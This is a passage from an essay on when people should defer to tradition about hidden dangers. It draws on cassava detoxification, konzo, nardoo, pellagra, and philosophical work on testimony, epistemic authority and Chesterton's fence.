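Diet makes that harder to judge. The body uses sulphur from protein to turn cyanide into a less toxic substance. Many Amazonians eat a lot of fish, which provides the right kind of protein as well as iodine, which helps prevent goitre. McKey and colleagues found no South American studies that measured cyanide or its products in people's blood or urine, so they can't say how much of the region's good health comes from the preparation and how much from the fish. They worry that people who eat less fish because of mercury pollution could become more vulnerable to cassava, even if they prepare it as before.

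### Better bread

Mercier and Morin suspected that Tukanoan women had an ordinary reason to let the fibre and starch rest, so they emailed Dufour to ask whether resting affected the taste. She replied that the delay allowed more fermentation, which gave the bread a sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture. The Tukanoans preferred both, and people often commented on how well a particular woman made her bread.

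This reply weakens Henrich's example. The mother in his example has a motive to cut steps because the work is long and dull. The hard work is in the scraping, grating and washing, and Mercier and Morin argue that these early stages have obvious benefits, since they make the food less bitter and prevent sudden illness. Only the resting step has no obvious health benefit, and Dufour described it as "costly in time, but not effort." A mother who skipped it would save very little work and would have worse bread.

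Mercier and Morin concede that the preference may be acquired. Perhaps the Tukanoans first let the mixture rest because everyone else did, and came to like the taste because they grew up with it. To test this, Mercier and Morin suggest giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the delay. If most people preferred the rested bread, taste alone could explain how the custom began. If only people who had grown up with it did, copying might have come first. In either case, a Tukanoan woman today has reason to wait two days because she prefers the taste, whether or not she trusts her ancestors.

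In *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2017), the biologist and philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes point out that Henrich counts working out other people's goals and beliefs as part of cultural learning. Someone who learns in that way does not seem to be copying without asking what the behaviour is for. A Tukanoan girl who hears visitors praise her mother's bread can work out what her mother is trying to make, and then learn the whole method, including the wait, in order to make good bread herself.

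Part of Henrich's claim still holds despite this reply. A girl who lets the mixture rest for its flavour doesn't know that she is also removing cyanide. If a trader sold her a powder that made fresh dough taste sour, she could stop waiting and her bread would taste as good, but she wouldn't know that it was now dangerous.

Other evidence also suggests that Tukanoan women think mainly about the food they want to make. In *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) note that the women grow mostly high-cyanide varieties even though low-cyanide ones are available. In a later chapter, *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* (2017), they propose that higher yields may explain this preference, but find that women choosing a variety think most about the food they will make from it.

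People may even have developed the elaborate preparation before cassava became dangerous. Fresh cassava roots spoil soon after harvest, while flour and bread keep. McKey and colleagues describe a hypothesis in which early growers grated or soaked sweet roots and pressed out the water simply to make food they could store. This also removed cyanide, so growers no longer needed to avoid planting the more toxic, bitter varieties. These resisted pests better and yielded more, and over time they became common. If so, nobody had to discover how to make a deadly root safe, because people were already using the right method when the root became deadly. Testing this hypothesis would require genetic evidence about whether sweet varieties came first, which researchers did not have when McKey and colleagues wrote.

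### Whether the shortcut is a mistake

In *Reason isn't magic*, Hoffman objects to the lesson people draw from cassava. He points out that people who prepare it less thoroughly save a great deal of time, and that nobody seems to have compared this saving with the harm from cyanide. Many people eat convenience foods they believe are bad for them. Cassava also grows where other crops fail, so some of the people it slowly poisoned might otherwise have starved.

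A shorter method could therefore be a reasonable choice, but only for someone who has some idea of the risk. The mother in Henrich's example thinks she is saving several hours a day without any added risk. Even if the time saved turned out to be worth the risk, she would not have weighed the two. The harm may also fall on someone else, since the paralysis that cassava can cause mainly affects children and women of childbearing age.

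A later contribution to the same debate pointed out that cassava poisoning can be easy to notice. In one outbreak, people became dizzy and vomited within four to six hours of a meal. This is good evidence that a community eating bitter roots would soon learn to treat them with care. It does not show that anyone would learn about the slower harm, the subject of Henrich's argument. At most, it shows that the recipe is less opaque than he suggests, because people can discover for themselves why they need the early steps.

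Hoffman also complains that the comparison is unfair, saying that it sets perhaps a day's thought by one busy person against hundreds of years of trial and error, in a case that people chose because reasoning would do badly. Henrich could accept most of this, since his point is that one person's reasoning is no match for what many generations have learned, and Hoffman doesn't deny that. The cassava example can show that an unexplained practice sometimes beats an intelligent guess, but because of how people chose it, we can't infer from it how often that happens.

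### When the plant travelled without its cooks

Henrich offers the history of cassava in Africa as a test. The Portuguese brought the plant from South America about 400 years ago without the indigenous methods of preparing it. Cassava spread quickly because it grows in poor soil and survives drought. According to Henrich, effective methods of preparing it spread much more slowly, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem. He adds that in some places people do not process the roots at all or process them in ways that make them worse.

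McKey and colleagues agree that the knowledge probably did not arrive intact, and that poisoning has been most common where cassava was new. But in their account, African farmers later developed their own ways of removing the poison, sometimes quite unlike those used in Amazonia, and many of these work about as well. So people did rediscover how to make cassava safe, although it took generations. We cannot tell from that history whether they experimented deliberately or copied healthier neighbours.

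African cooks also differ in what they know about the poison. Women farmers in Malawi understood the danger and made use of it. They told researchers that they preferred bitter varieties because rodents and other pests left them alone, as did thieves, who would have to process the roots at once. In a Nigerian survey, by contrast, more than 90 per cent of farmers and 70 per cent of food processors did not think that cassava or its products were toxic. Yet many Nigerians eat cassava as *gari*, which is made by a method that removes more cyanide than most others.

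The Nigerian survey is better evidence for Henrich than his imaginary mother. It suggests that many people used an effective method without knowing they needed one. They could do so because the method produced a food they wanted. But they would have had little reason to refuse a quicker method that left more cyanide in the gari. McKey and colleagues warn against complacency for this reason, and cite an estimate that 9 per cent of Nigerians suffered from low-level cyanide poisoning.

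People have also passed on the preparation of cassava by teaching it. *Amazonia's Cassava and Manioc Through Historical Times* (Rival, 2025) describes a 2009 visit to a farm on the Rio Negro in Brazil, where the owners' forebears had moved during the rubber boom. Indigenous people taught the newcomers to grow bitter cassava and turn it into *farinha*, a toasted flour, and the family still sang songs it had learned from them. These migrants received the plant, the method and the warning together. Brazilians also have separate words for bitter cassava (*mandioca*) and sweet cassava (*macaxeira*), so the name can serve as a warning.

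One of Rival's companions was Omari, a Waorani woman from Ecuador who had grown only sweet cassava. When the owners' daughter, Armenia, told her that the roots were poisonous, Omari dug one up, scratched off some skin and raised it to her mouth to taste. Armenia shouted at her to stop and said she might die. Omari didn't argue, but Rival could see that she didn't believe her. The root looked just like the ones Omari grew at home, so everything she knew about cassava suggested that it was safe.

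By 2024, Omari had accepted the warning but had her own explanation for it. She told Rival that the roots on the Rio Negro were poisonous because of the hot sun and dry soil there. Drought can raise the cyanide in cassava, but Armenia's roots were poisonous mainly because they were a bitter variety. If Omari relied on her own explanation, she might wrongly trust a bitter root from a cool, wet field. Rival wrote about the visit largely from memory about 15 years later, so her account of the conversation may not be exact.

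Rival also thinks that researchers, including herself, have paid too little attention to what people like to eat and sell. Farinha fed rubber tappers and their families, and people traded it. In 1818, a governor in the Rio Negro region demanded a third of the cassava harvest from Indigenous villages. Making farinha was sociable work, and Rival's party found friends and relatives laughing around a huge heap of roots. People therefore had good reasons to keep using a laborious method, whether or not they thought about slow poisoning.

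### Hunger in Mozambique

In 1981, an epidemic of *konzo* paralysed more than 1,000 people in northern Mozambique. Konzo is a sudden, permanent weakness of the legs that affects people who have eaten badly processed cassava and too little protein, usually for several weeks. The epidemic came during a severe drought, when other crops had failed and people depended more than usual on bitter cassava, which survives drought better than sweet varieties. Drought can also make the roots more toxic. According to the official investigation, which McKey and colleagues cite, families had shortened the time they dried the roots in the sun.

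The physician Hans Rosling, who was working in the area, gave a slightly different account in his book *Factfulness*, which a reader quoted in a comment on Mercier and Morin's essay. He wrote that everyone had always known cassava needed three days of processing. But the harvest had been terrible, and the government was paying the highest price ever for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field.

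On either account, these people left out steps because they were hungry, not because they had forgotten the recipe or decided that it was superstition. As in the famine calculation for the imaginary valley, someone who needs food badly enough may reasonably eat food she would otherwise refuse. More respect for tradition would not have given these families anything else to eat. McKey and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble with cassava in Africa comes from a lack of choice rather than knowledge.

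The chance to earn money can also lead people to shorten food processing. In what was then Zaire, a new road to the capital made cassava the main cash crop of one region, and people there began to process it for less time.

Mercier replied to the reader that Rosling seemed to be describing the symptoms of sudden poisoning, so people would easily know why not to eat raw cassava. But konzo is different from sudden poisoning, and Rosling wrote that nobody in the area had ever seen or heard of its symptoms. People had therefore kept to a three-day process without having seen the paralysis it prevented, much as Henrich would predict. They knew the process made the root fit to eat, but they probably did not know that cutting it short for a few weeks would leave some of them permanently unable to walk normally.

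Ignorance may have contributed in another way. Later researchers found about 40 parts per million of cyanide in cassava flour from northern Mozambican markets in a normal year, and between 100 and 200 in a drought year. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 10, so even in normal years the usual method left about four times the recommended maximum. Most people had no symptoms, so they couldn't tell how small their margin of safety was. On the coast, where the epidemic was milder, eating fish probably gave people some protection.

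### Burke, Wills and nardoo

The deaths of the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills have become another popular warning against copying only part of a recipe. In 1861, after crossing Australia from Melbourne to the north coast, they and their companion John King were stranded with little food at Cooper Creek in the interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose hard spore cases can be ground into flour. The men later gathered nardoo and made their own flour. They ate large amounts but grew steadily weaker, and Burke and Wills were dead by early July.

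Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys thiamine (vitamin B1). A severe lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which damages the nerves and heart and weakens the legs. In 1994, John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed that beriberi had killed the explorers because they did not prepare nardoo as the Yandruwandha did. Descriptions of the traditional method include roasting the spore cases and mixing the flour with plenty of water, which should both limit the enzyme's effect. On this view, the explorers copied the gathering and grinding but left out the steps that made the food safe.

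Thiamine loss fits some of the evidence. Wills wrote in his journal that he had a good appetite and enjoyed the nardoo but got no nourishment from it. King, who survived, had lasting nerve damage. But the timing suggests nardoo was not the whole cause. Wills described the men's legs as "almost paralysed" when they reached Cooper Creek on 21 April, before they had started eating it. Four months of hard travel and short rations could already have left them short of thiamine and other nutrients. Afterwards they ate very little fat or protein and spent cold nights in worn-out clothes. No doctor examined the bodies in time to tell beriberi from starvation. The nardoo probably made them worse, but nobody can say whether preparing it properly would have saved them.

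King's survival is also poor evidence that the recipe made the difference. He had eaten the same home-made flour as the others. After they died, the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him fish as well as nardoo until a rescue party arrived in September. He gained properly prepared flour, but also a better diet and the help of people who knew how to live there.

The Yandruwandha could not have told the explorers about an enzyme or a vitamin, but they could have shown them the whole method. Burke, however, had discouraged contact. By King's account, he once knocked away fish that the Yandruwandha were offering and ordered King to fire over their heads. So the explorers may never have seen the steps they left out. They are a better example of people who lost knowledge by driving away their teachers than of people who considered a tradition and rejected it.

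### Maize without lime

European settlers skipped the Mexican practice of soaking maize in a lime solution. The lime frees niacin, a vitamin that the body otherwise can't absorb well from the grain. People who eat little except untreated maize can develop pellagra, which causes a rash, diarrhoea, confusion and sometimes death. The Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described the disease in 1735, and it later became common among poor people in northern Italy and the American South. Slate Star Codex puts the American total at three million cases and up to 100,000 deaths.

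Mexican cooks had reasons to soak maize in an alkaline solution even if they knew nothing about pellagra. Soaking loosens the tough hulls, makes the grain easier to grind and produces a dough that holds together in a tortilla. Europeans had mills that could grind dry grain, and they made porridge and bread instead of tortillas, so soaking had few visible benefits for them. It would still have helped protect them from pellagra, but nobody on either side of the Atlantic knew that.

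The cause of pellagra was still disputed in 1914, when Joseph Goldberger, a physician in the US Public Health Service, began to study it. Many doctors thought it was an infection. Goldberger noticed that patients in asylums developed it while the staff who looked after them did not, and he suspected that their different diets were the reason. At two orphanages in Mississippi, he arranged for the children to have more milk, eggs, meat and beans, and pellagra almost disappeared. In 1915, he gave 11 volunteers at a prison farm a poor diet based largely on maize, white flour, rice and sugar. Six developed signs of pellagra within about six months, while other prisoners stayed free of it. To rule out infection, he and other volunteers then injected themselves with patients' blood and swallowed their scabs and excrement, and none developed the disease.

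Goldberger therefore needed only a few years of reasoning and experiment to learn how to prevent pellagra. He did so without rediscovering the Mexican method or knowing which vitamin was missing. His success counts against the idea that reasoning cannot uncover slow harms. But he could compare whole institutions and control what people ate for months, which no farmer's wife could do in her kitchen. He was also studying a disease that a better diet could usually cure if treatment began early enough. He could not have tested death caps on volunteers this way. He also began almost 180 years after Casal described the disease.

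Pellagra persisted after its cure was known because many southern families could not afford milk and fresh meat, and lived on cornmeal, molasses and fatty pork. In South Carolina mill villages, Goldberger and the economist Edgar Sydenstricker found that pellagra was most common in the poorest households. Better-off neighbours could eat the same untreated cornmeal safely because they ate other foods with it. As in Mozambique, people fell ill when they had too little else to eat.

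Scientists identified niacin as the missing vitamin in 1937. American companies then mainly added niacin to flour, bread and cornmeal, although Slate Star Codex describes the remedy as an industrial version of the Mexican soaking process. Lime would have been a cheap remedy for poor families decades earlier. But experiments on rats did not show until around 1950 that treating maize with lime made it better at preventing the deficiency, and by then pellagra had almost disappeared from the United States.

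## The argument for deferring to tradition, premise by premise

Soaking maize protected Mexican families from pellagra for centuries before anyone could have told them so. Cases like this suggest a general argument for following traditions about dangers. It has four premises:

1. You cannot test the matter safely, and your own reasoning about it is less reliable than the tradition.
2. What happened to people in the past shaped the tradition.
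3. Conditions have not changed since then in ways that matter.
4. You can tell which tradition to trust.

The conclusion is that you should follow the tradition. Some philosophers would add that you should set your own reasons aside altogether. Either way, you have to take other people's word for something, and philosophers disagree about what entitles anyone to do that.

### Whether a warning needs independent support

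David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people have reason to believe testimony only because they have found that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Thomas Reid argued instead that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He pointed out that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow with age, but children believe almost anything at first and become more careful later.

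The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected to Hume that most people have checked very few of the reports they rely on, and that they usually check those against other reports. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) defends a view closer to Reid's. Nobody can prove that their own faculties are reliable without using them, so everyone has to start by trusting themselves. Zagzebski argues that consistency then requires some trust in other people, whose faculties are much the same. On her view, another person's belief is always some reason to agree, though other evidence may easily outweigh it.

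Hume's test is hard to apply to deadly dangers. A girl can check her grandmother's claim that nettles sting, but not the claim that a certain mushroom kills. If the grandmother is right about nettles, she is probably honest and observant. But she has touched nettles and has never eaten the mushroom, so being right about nettles is only limited evidence that she is right about the mushroom.

The dispute matters less than it seems when someone is deciding whether to obey a warning. The newcomer in the imaginary valley should refuse a plant if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that it is lethal. Even if she thinks, with Hume, that she has only slight evidence for a warning, she can still have enough reason to obey it. The dispute matters more when someone tells her a plant is safe, because she then needs enough evidence to bring the chance of death below 1 per cent. A general presumption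 that people tell the truth is too weak for that.

### Setting your own reasons aside

The idea of preemption comes from a theory of political authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an official normally has authority over citizens if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following the official's directives than by judging for themselves. The directive then replaces their own reasons on the matter. Zagzebski extends this to belief. She argues that if people conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their other reasons.

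Both philosophers rely on an argument about accuracy, which Raz illustrates with an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. Suppose his adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, he is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in 42 per cent of cases, and the adviser is right in six out of seven of those. If the investor always follows her, he will be right 90 per cent of the time. If he follows his own opinion in a quarter of their disagreements, with no way of telling which quarter is best, he will be right 82.5 per cent of the time.

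Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects this argument for it. An investor must either sell or keep his shares, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the investor formed a belief only when he and his adviser agreed, he would believe something false in 4 per cent of cases instead of 10 per cent, but he would have no opinion in 42 per cent. Zagzebski replies that the adviser can suspend judgement too, and that the investor should then do the same. She concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about believing truths could reasonably suspend judgement more often. With these figures, a false belief would have to be more than six times as bad as a true one is good before the investor should suspend judgement whenever he and his adviser disagree.

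Suspending judgement is little help to someone deciding whether to eat a plant, since she must still either eat it or leave it. But Keren also points out that Raz's argument depends on how bad each mistake would be. It works if selling wrongly and keeping wrongly are equally bad, but in the valley, eating a poisonous plant is far worse than leaving a safe one. If the newcomer relied only on her own inspection, she would lose an average of 2.4 per plant, so her judgement is much worse than the tradition, but it still improves her decisions if she uses it only to reject plants that the tradition permits.

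Keren's own case for preemption begins with trust. Parents who trust a babysitter don't hide cameras in the house, and someone who trusts a speaker doesn't weigh all the other evidence as a precaution. This seems right as an account of trust, but if a mistake could be fatal, a person may have good reason to take precautions even against the errors of someone she trusts.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set aside all her own reasons cannot recognize when an authority says something absurd or monstrous. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are weighed alongside other evidence. Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, discusses a reply by Thomas Grundmann. If a doctor prescribes 40,000 doses of a painkiller every hour, the patient can conclude that the doctor is drunk, exhausted or joking, and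 temporarily stop treating the doctor as an authority. This would save the patient, but only because she used what she already knew about painkillers, so she cannot have set that knowledge aside completely.

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, considers someone who already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. It would be strange if discovering this agreement required her to discard her own reasons. He proposes a "Socratic" account instead, in which an authority also helps people see how much weight their own reasons deserve.

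Leonard's own objection concerns people who know a great deal but are not yet experts. In his example, a physician called Phyllis tells Fiona, whose foot hurts, that she has condition A. Irene, a talented medical intern, has studied the same test results. Leonard thinks that Fiona should be a little more confident of the diagnosis if Irene agrees, and a little less if Irene thinks it is condition B. But if Phyllis's opinion replaces all of Fiona's other reasons, Irene's opinion should make no difference.

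It could make a large difference. Suppose that the two conditions are equally likely beforehand, that Phyllis is right 90 per cent of the time and Irene 80 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Fiona should then be about 97 per cent sure of condition A if they agree, but only 69 per cent sure if they disagree. A defender of preemption could reply that Phyllis has heard Irene's opinion, so Fiona should be as confident as Phyllis is after taking it into account. That works if Phyllis does so and tells Fiona how sure she is, but people who pass on a taboo rarely say how sure they are.

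*To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) concludes that nobody should ever believe something preemptively. Preemption is easier to defend as a rule for action. A forager who knows she becomes overconfident when hungry may do better to decide in advance never to eat a forbidden plant, whatever she thinks of it at the time. She can follow that rule without changing what she believes about any plant.

### Whether a tradition can be an authority

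An expert has reasons for her beliefs, but perhaps nobody knows, or ever knew, the reason for a tradition. On Keren's account this is a problem, because an expert can't create a reason to believe something just by saying it, the way a government can create a reason to drive on the left by ordering people to do so. If she has no good reason to believe it herself, her word gives other people only a misleading one.

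Some traditions meet Keren's condition because they are old testimony. In *Knowledge From Vice*, Levy and Alfano retell Henrich's story of Paralji, an Aboriginal elder in the Australian desert. During a drought in the 1940s, even the most reliable waterhole he knew failed. He led his group about 600 kilometres through country he had never seen, using ceremonial songs to find the way between waterholes, and they survived. Paralji had no evidence of his own about those waterholes, but whoever first put them into the songs presumably did.

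Other traditions may have spread without any such witness. If families who happened to rest their cassava for two days stayed healthier, and their neighbours copied them, the custom could have become common without anyone learning that it removed poison. Nobody would then have had a good reason for the custom, and on Keren's account a later cook could not get one simply by trusting her ancestors.

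She might still rely on the custom as she would on an instrument. Zagzebski allows that even a satellite navigation device, which has no reasons, can be an authority for a driver. But the driver has evidence that the device is reliable, because it usually gets her where she wants to go. A woman who obeys a ban on a harmless plant gets no such evidence, because she would also stay well if the plant were dangerous.

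Zagzebski also defends the authority of communities. She argues that a member should believe what her community believes if she judges that the belief will survive her own careful reflection better than anything she could work out independently. This standard is too easy to meet when nobody dares to test a belief, because even a false belief may then survive a lifetime of reflection. She adds that a community must listen to outside criticism and to dissent among its members. Such criticism could expose a false belief, but only if the critics have some evidence.

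### Whether tradition is the better judge

Levy and Alfano support the first premise by arguing that people have often survived through habits that philosophers usually regard as intellectual vices. Learners copy steps they don't understand, teachers dogmatically insist on every step, and few people experiment. Levy and Alfano think someone who tried to reason out each step of a recipe could easily leave out one that mattered.

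They cite experiments showing how readily children imitate. In one, an adult pulled sweets closer using a rake with its tines down, so that many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, but children tended to copy the adult. In another, children watched an adult turn on a light with her head, and many then did the same. In a later version, far fewer copied her when her hands were occupied. The children seem to have realized that she was using her head only because her hands were occupied, so their copying was not entirely blind.

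According to Levy and Alfano, a false explanation can protect a useful practice. People may drop a step that seems pointless, but they will keep it if they think spirits require it. Naskapi hunters in eastern Canada used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Levy and Alfano, following Henrich, suggest that this made the hunters' choices more random and stopped them from acting on patterns that weren't there. A hunter who knew the cracks were random might have ignored them whenever he had a hunch. Levy and Alfano also cite the Fijian food taboos, but these are a poor example of a practice that needs a false explanation, since some women on Yasawa obeyed them without any explanation.

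Levy and Alfano think these habits often lead to knowledge, but they don't want schools to teach them. They say people are already deferential enough, and trying to think for themselves may help them strike the right balance. They admit this is speculative. They refuse to call the habits virtues, because a child who copies a useful practice deserves little credit for getting it right. The teacher may deserve no more, since she may have passed on a false explanation along with the practice.

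Like the cassava case on its own, their examples do not show how often a tradition is more reliable than an individual's own judgment. A source can also be more reliable than we are without being reliable enough to believe. Keren imagines Al, who knows he would probably be wrong about some question, and Sue, a student who is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Al would not be justified in believing what Sue believes, but if he had to act on either her guess or his own, he should choose hers. Likewise, a villager can have good reason to follow an unreliable tradition if her own guesses are even less reliable.

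### Whether experience shaped the tradition

The second premise explains how a tradition could be reliable even if nobody reasoned it out. Burns (2020), in *Conservatism*, uses this idea to argue that people can know how they ought to act by deferring to tradition. He assumes that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs of that kind and is not true merely by luck. He argues that groups tend to keep rules that help their members survive and have children, and that it is usually right to follow rules that meet people's needs. In a society where most traditions meet people's needs, a person could gain knowledge by deferring to them.

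Burns considers an objection from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who describe several ways harmful traditions can last. Some benefit a powerful minority, and others spread because people copy a prestigious person's mistakes. A tradition may also survive when most people would be better off without it, because nobody wants to be the first to stop. Once foot-binding was widespread in China, for example, a family that refused to bind a daughter's feet could ruin her chances of marriage.

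Burns replies that these examples show only that cultural evolution can produce bad traditions, not that it usually does. That is fair, but he has not shown that most traditions are good either. Some have had little chance to improve through experience. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, acknowledges that in many societies, for most of history, deferring to medical authorities did not bring people closer to the truth about treatment. Many patients recover whatever a healer does, so even a useless treatment can seem to work.

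False alarms create a further problem for Burns, because 86 per cent of the forbidden plants in the valley are harmless. If a villager believes that every forbidden plant is poisonous, most of her beliefs are false, and by Burns's standard even the true ones are not knowledge. But if she believes only that she ought not to eat them, and has no other evidence about them, she is right about all of them, because each has a 13.6 per cent chance of being lethal. Burns's argument concerns beliefs about what people ought to do. The villager could therefore know that she should leave a plant alone without knowing whether it is poisonous.

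Harpine (1993), in *The Appeal to Tradition*, suggests ways to judge whether experience could have improved a tradition. The environment should have been stable for a long time, and people should have tried many alternatives. An argument for change deserves more weight if it favours something people have never tried or have suppressed without trying. Harpine once suggested to a church committee that the church start a youth choir. The appalled members told him that the church had never had one. Their tradition was only 30 years old, and the church was losing its younger members.

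By Harpine's standard, a ban that everyone has always obeyed deserves less confidence than its age suggests, because people may have followed it for 500 years without learning what happens to those who break it.

### Whether conditions have changed

A tradition that once protected people can become useless or harmful. Harpine discusses people around the Mediterranean who eat fava beans, although the beans make some of them seriously ill. Those who fall ill have an inherited trait that gives some protection against malaria, and researchers have proposed that eating the beans adds to that protection. If they are right, a country that got rid of malaria would lose the custom's benefit and keep the illness. People who had never known about the benefit would not notice that it had gone.

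The English writer G. K. Chesterton thought that not knowing the purpose of something was a reason to leave it alone. *Chesterton's Fence vs. The Five Monkeys* (critter.blog, 2022) quotes his story of two reformers who find a fence across a road. One sees no use for it and wants to remove it. The other tells him to go away and think, and refuses to let him remove it until he can explain its use. The post adds that building a fence is hard work, so there must have been a good reason for it.

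Chesterton would let a reformer remove the fence once he had learned why it was there and found that its purpose was bad or no longer mattered. But many taboos were never designed. If a custom spread because the people who followed it happened to survive, there may be no intended purpose for the reformer to find. He then has to ask whether the custom could have protected people, and whether it still does.

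Chesterton's advice also fails when nobody can recover the reason. *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected* gives the example of a road that is pink for a reason known only to someone who has died. Nobody would conclude that the road must stay pink for ever. The paper suggests keeping an unexplained fence if it costs nothing to maintain, but reconsidering if it costs a million a year. Taken strictly, Chesterton's rule could even protect a senseless custom better than a sensible one, because people can judge a known reason no longer good enough.

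If people have forgotten why they have a rule, that may be evidence that they no longer need it. A comment in the online discussion *A stronger case for Chesterton's fence can be made* offers this Bayesian argument against applying Chesterton's fence to cultural practices. If a danger is still present, people have more occasion to talk about it and so to remember the reason for the rule.

This argument may still be too weak to overturn a ban on a plant that may be deadly. Suppose that people in the valley have forgotten the reasons for 30 per cent of the bans on lethal plants and 60 per cent of the bans on harmless ones. A forgotten reason halves the odds that a plant is lethal, lowering the probability from 13.6 to 7.3 per cent. The newcomer should still refuse it, because that is more than seven times her threshold. She should eat it only if people were about 16 times as likely to forget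 the reason for a ban on a harmless plant as the reason for a ban on a lethal one.

The argument is weaker still for a causally opaque practice, because people may never have known the reason for it and so can't have forgotten it. When a mother on Yasawa can't explain why she avoids moray eel, that is little evidence about whether the eel has become safe, since her great-grandmother may not have known the reason either.

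### Which tradition to trust

Someone who decides to follow tradition may still have to choose between traditions. Levy and Alfano describe the British explorer John Franklin's expedition, whose ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s. Everyone aboard died, although the local Netsilik people regard the island as especially rich in resources. Franklin's men had their own traditions, but these came from people who had never had to live off the land in the Arctic.

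Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, make a similar point about explorers who rejected Indigenous people's advice about food. Levy had used the explorers in *Bad Beliefs* as an example of people who suffered because they failed to defer. Simpson and Handfield reply that the explorers deferred all the time, for instance about navigation, and that their mistake was to defer only to people like themselves.

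In the same book, Levy argued that people who reject established science often do so rationally, because they defer to those whom their own community treats as experts. He concluded that improving the information around them would do more good than teaching them critical thinking. Simpson and Handfield agree about improving the information, but they accuse him of licensing uncritical deference, which would make it rational to believe almost anything a favourite preacher or podcaster said.

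Simpson and Handfield's main example is a member of a doomsday cult. Its clever, charismatic leader predicts that the world will end on a certain date. When the date passes, he says the end will come a year later. The member asks another apparently credible person, who tells him that he has joined a cult. The member now has two supposed authorities who disagree, so he cannot choose between them just by deferring. He may be unable to check the leader's astronomy, but he can see that the leader is making excuses. Simpson and Handfield think that he should stop deferring to the leader, and that Levy's account cannot explain why.

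They also argue that a group learns best if some of its members defer and others question. They compare this to designing learning algorithms, which must divide their time between using what they have already learned and exploring for something better. If everyone defers, mistakes may last, so it becomes more useful for someone to explore.

Levy replies that he never defended uncritical deference, although he accepts some of the blame for the misunderstanding. In his view, testimony is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about what the other evidence supports. If a botanist says that a plant is poisonous, her opinion is evidence that the facts she knows support that conclusion. A rational listener gives her opinion weight even if the claim sounds unlikely.

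Levy also argues that people already judge testimony critically, through what the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues call *epistemic vigilance*. People consider whether a speaker is competent, whether she has a motive to mislead them and whether her claim is plausible. Levy thinks people develop these abilities as they grow up and that training could improve them only slightly. He gives the example of elections, where being listed first on the ballot helps a candidate only among voters who have no other basis for choosing.

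Levy agrees that the cult member should be critical, but he rejects a general rule of distrusting anyone who seems to explain away a failed prediction. Climate sceptics accuse scientists of doing this when the scientists say "climate change" instead of "global warming". Levy thinks that someone who believes she has caught an expert in an error should usually suspect that she is wrong herself, and that she should not reject the expert's view without help from others who know the subject. He agrees with Simpson and Handfield that groups need dissent, but thinks people should mostly dissent about subjects they know well.

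This is good advice for someone who can find independent experts, but a cult member may know only experts whom the leader has approved. Levy also has to assume that vigilance works fairly well, and his earlier paper with Alfano gives reasons to doubt that it does. They cite evidence that people become more willing to accept a claim when they hear it repeatedly, regardless of whether one person repeats it or several do. People are also less likely to accept a claim printed in a hard-to-read typeface. A newcomer who hears the same rumour ten times from one neighbour may therefore be as convinced as if ten people had discovered the danger separately.

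Levy's reply does show that a person who responds properly to misleading evidence can be rational and still be wrong. But a woman who eats a death cap because an experienced friend said it was safe will be just as ill, however rational she was to trust him. Levy accepts that people need accurate signs of reliability, which is why he wants to improve the information around them.

In some places, an outsider can see good evidence that the local people know how to survive. Harpine suggests looking at how well people in a culture live with the resources they have. The Netsilik lived on an island where Franklin's men died, so a stranded sailor would have had good reason to copy how they hunted, dressed and built houses, even before he understood any of it. He would have had less reason to adopt all their taboos, because a group can live well even if many of its taboos protect nobody.

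## Why false warnings survive

False warnings can survive because people who obey them don't find out that they are false. Someone who wrongly believes that a berry is deadly doesn't eat it and stays well, as she expected, whereas someone who wrongly believes that it is safe may learn of her mistake when she eats it. Even people who know their surroundings as well as the Netsilik did can therefore go on obeying warnings that protect nobody.

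### Untested, unsafe to test, or protected by excuses

Some false warnings last because nobody has tested them, although somebody could. The advice to keep peanuts away from babies went untested for years. Others last because nobody can test them safely, as when the only way to find out whether a berry kills is to eat it. Still others survive a test because people explain away the result. If a man eats a forbidden berry and stays well, his neighbours may say that the spirits spared him this time.

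The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "Everyone who eats this berry dies within a week" is falsifiable even if nobody has ever eaten the berry and trying it would be reckless, because one person who survived the week would refute it. A safer test could also settle the question. The claim about the spirits is unfalsifiable if its defenders would not count any number of survivors against it, in which case no test could settle it.

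Some excuses for a failed warning are reasonable. Most fish of the forbidden species on Yasawa carry too little toxin to make anyone ill, so a woman who eats barracuda and stays well provides only weak evidence against the taboo. But this kind of excuse becomes less plausible as more people survive. Suppose that lethal plants in the imaginary valley kill only half of the people who eat them, and that a forbidden plant starts with a 13.6 per cent chance of being lethal. After one person eats it and survives, the chance falls to about 7.3 per cent, and after five survivors it is about 0.5 per cent. If the spirits can spare anyone any number of times, however, people are just as likely to survive a deadly berry as a harmless one, and the chance stays at 13.6 per cent no matter how many survive.

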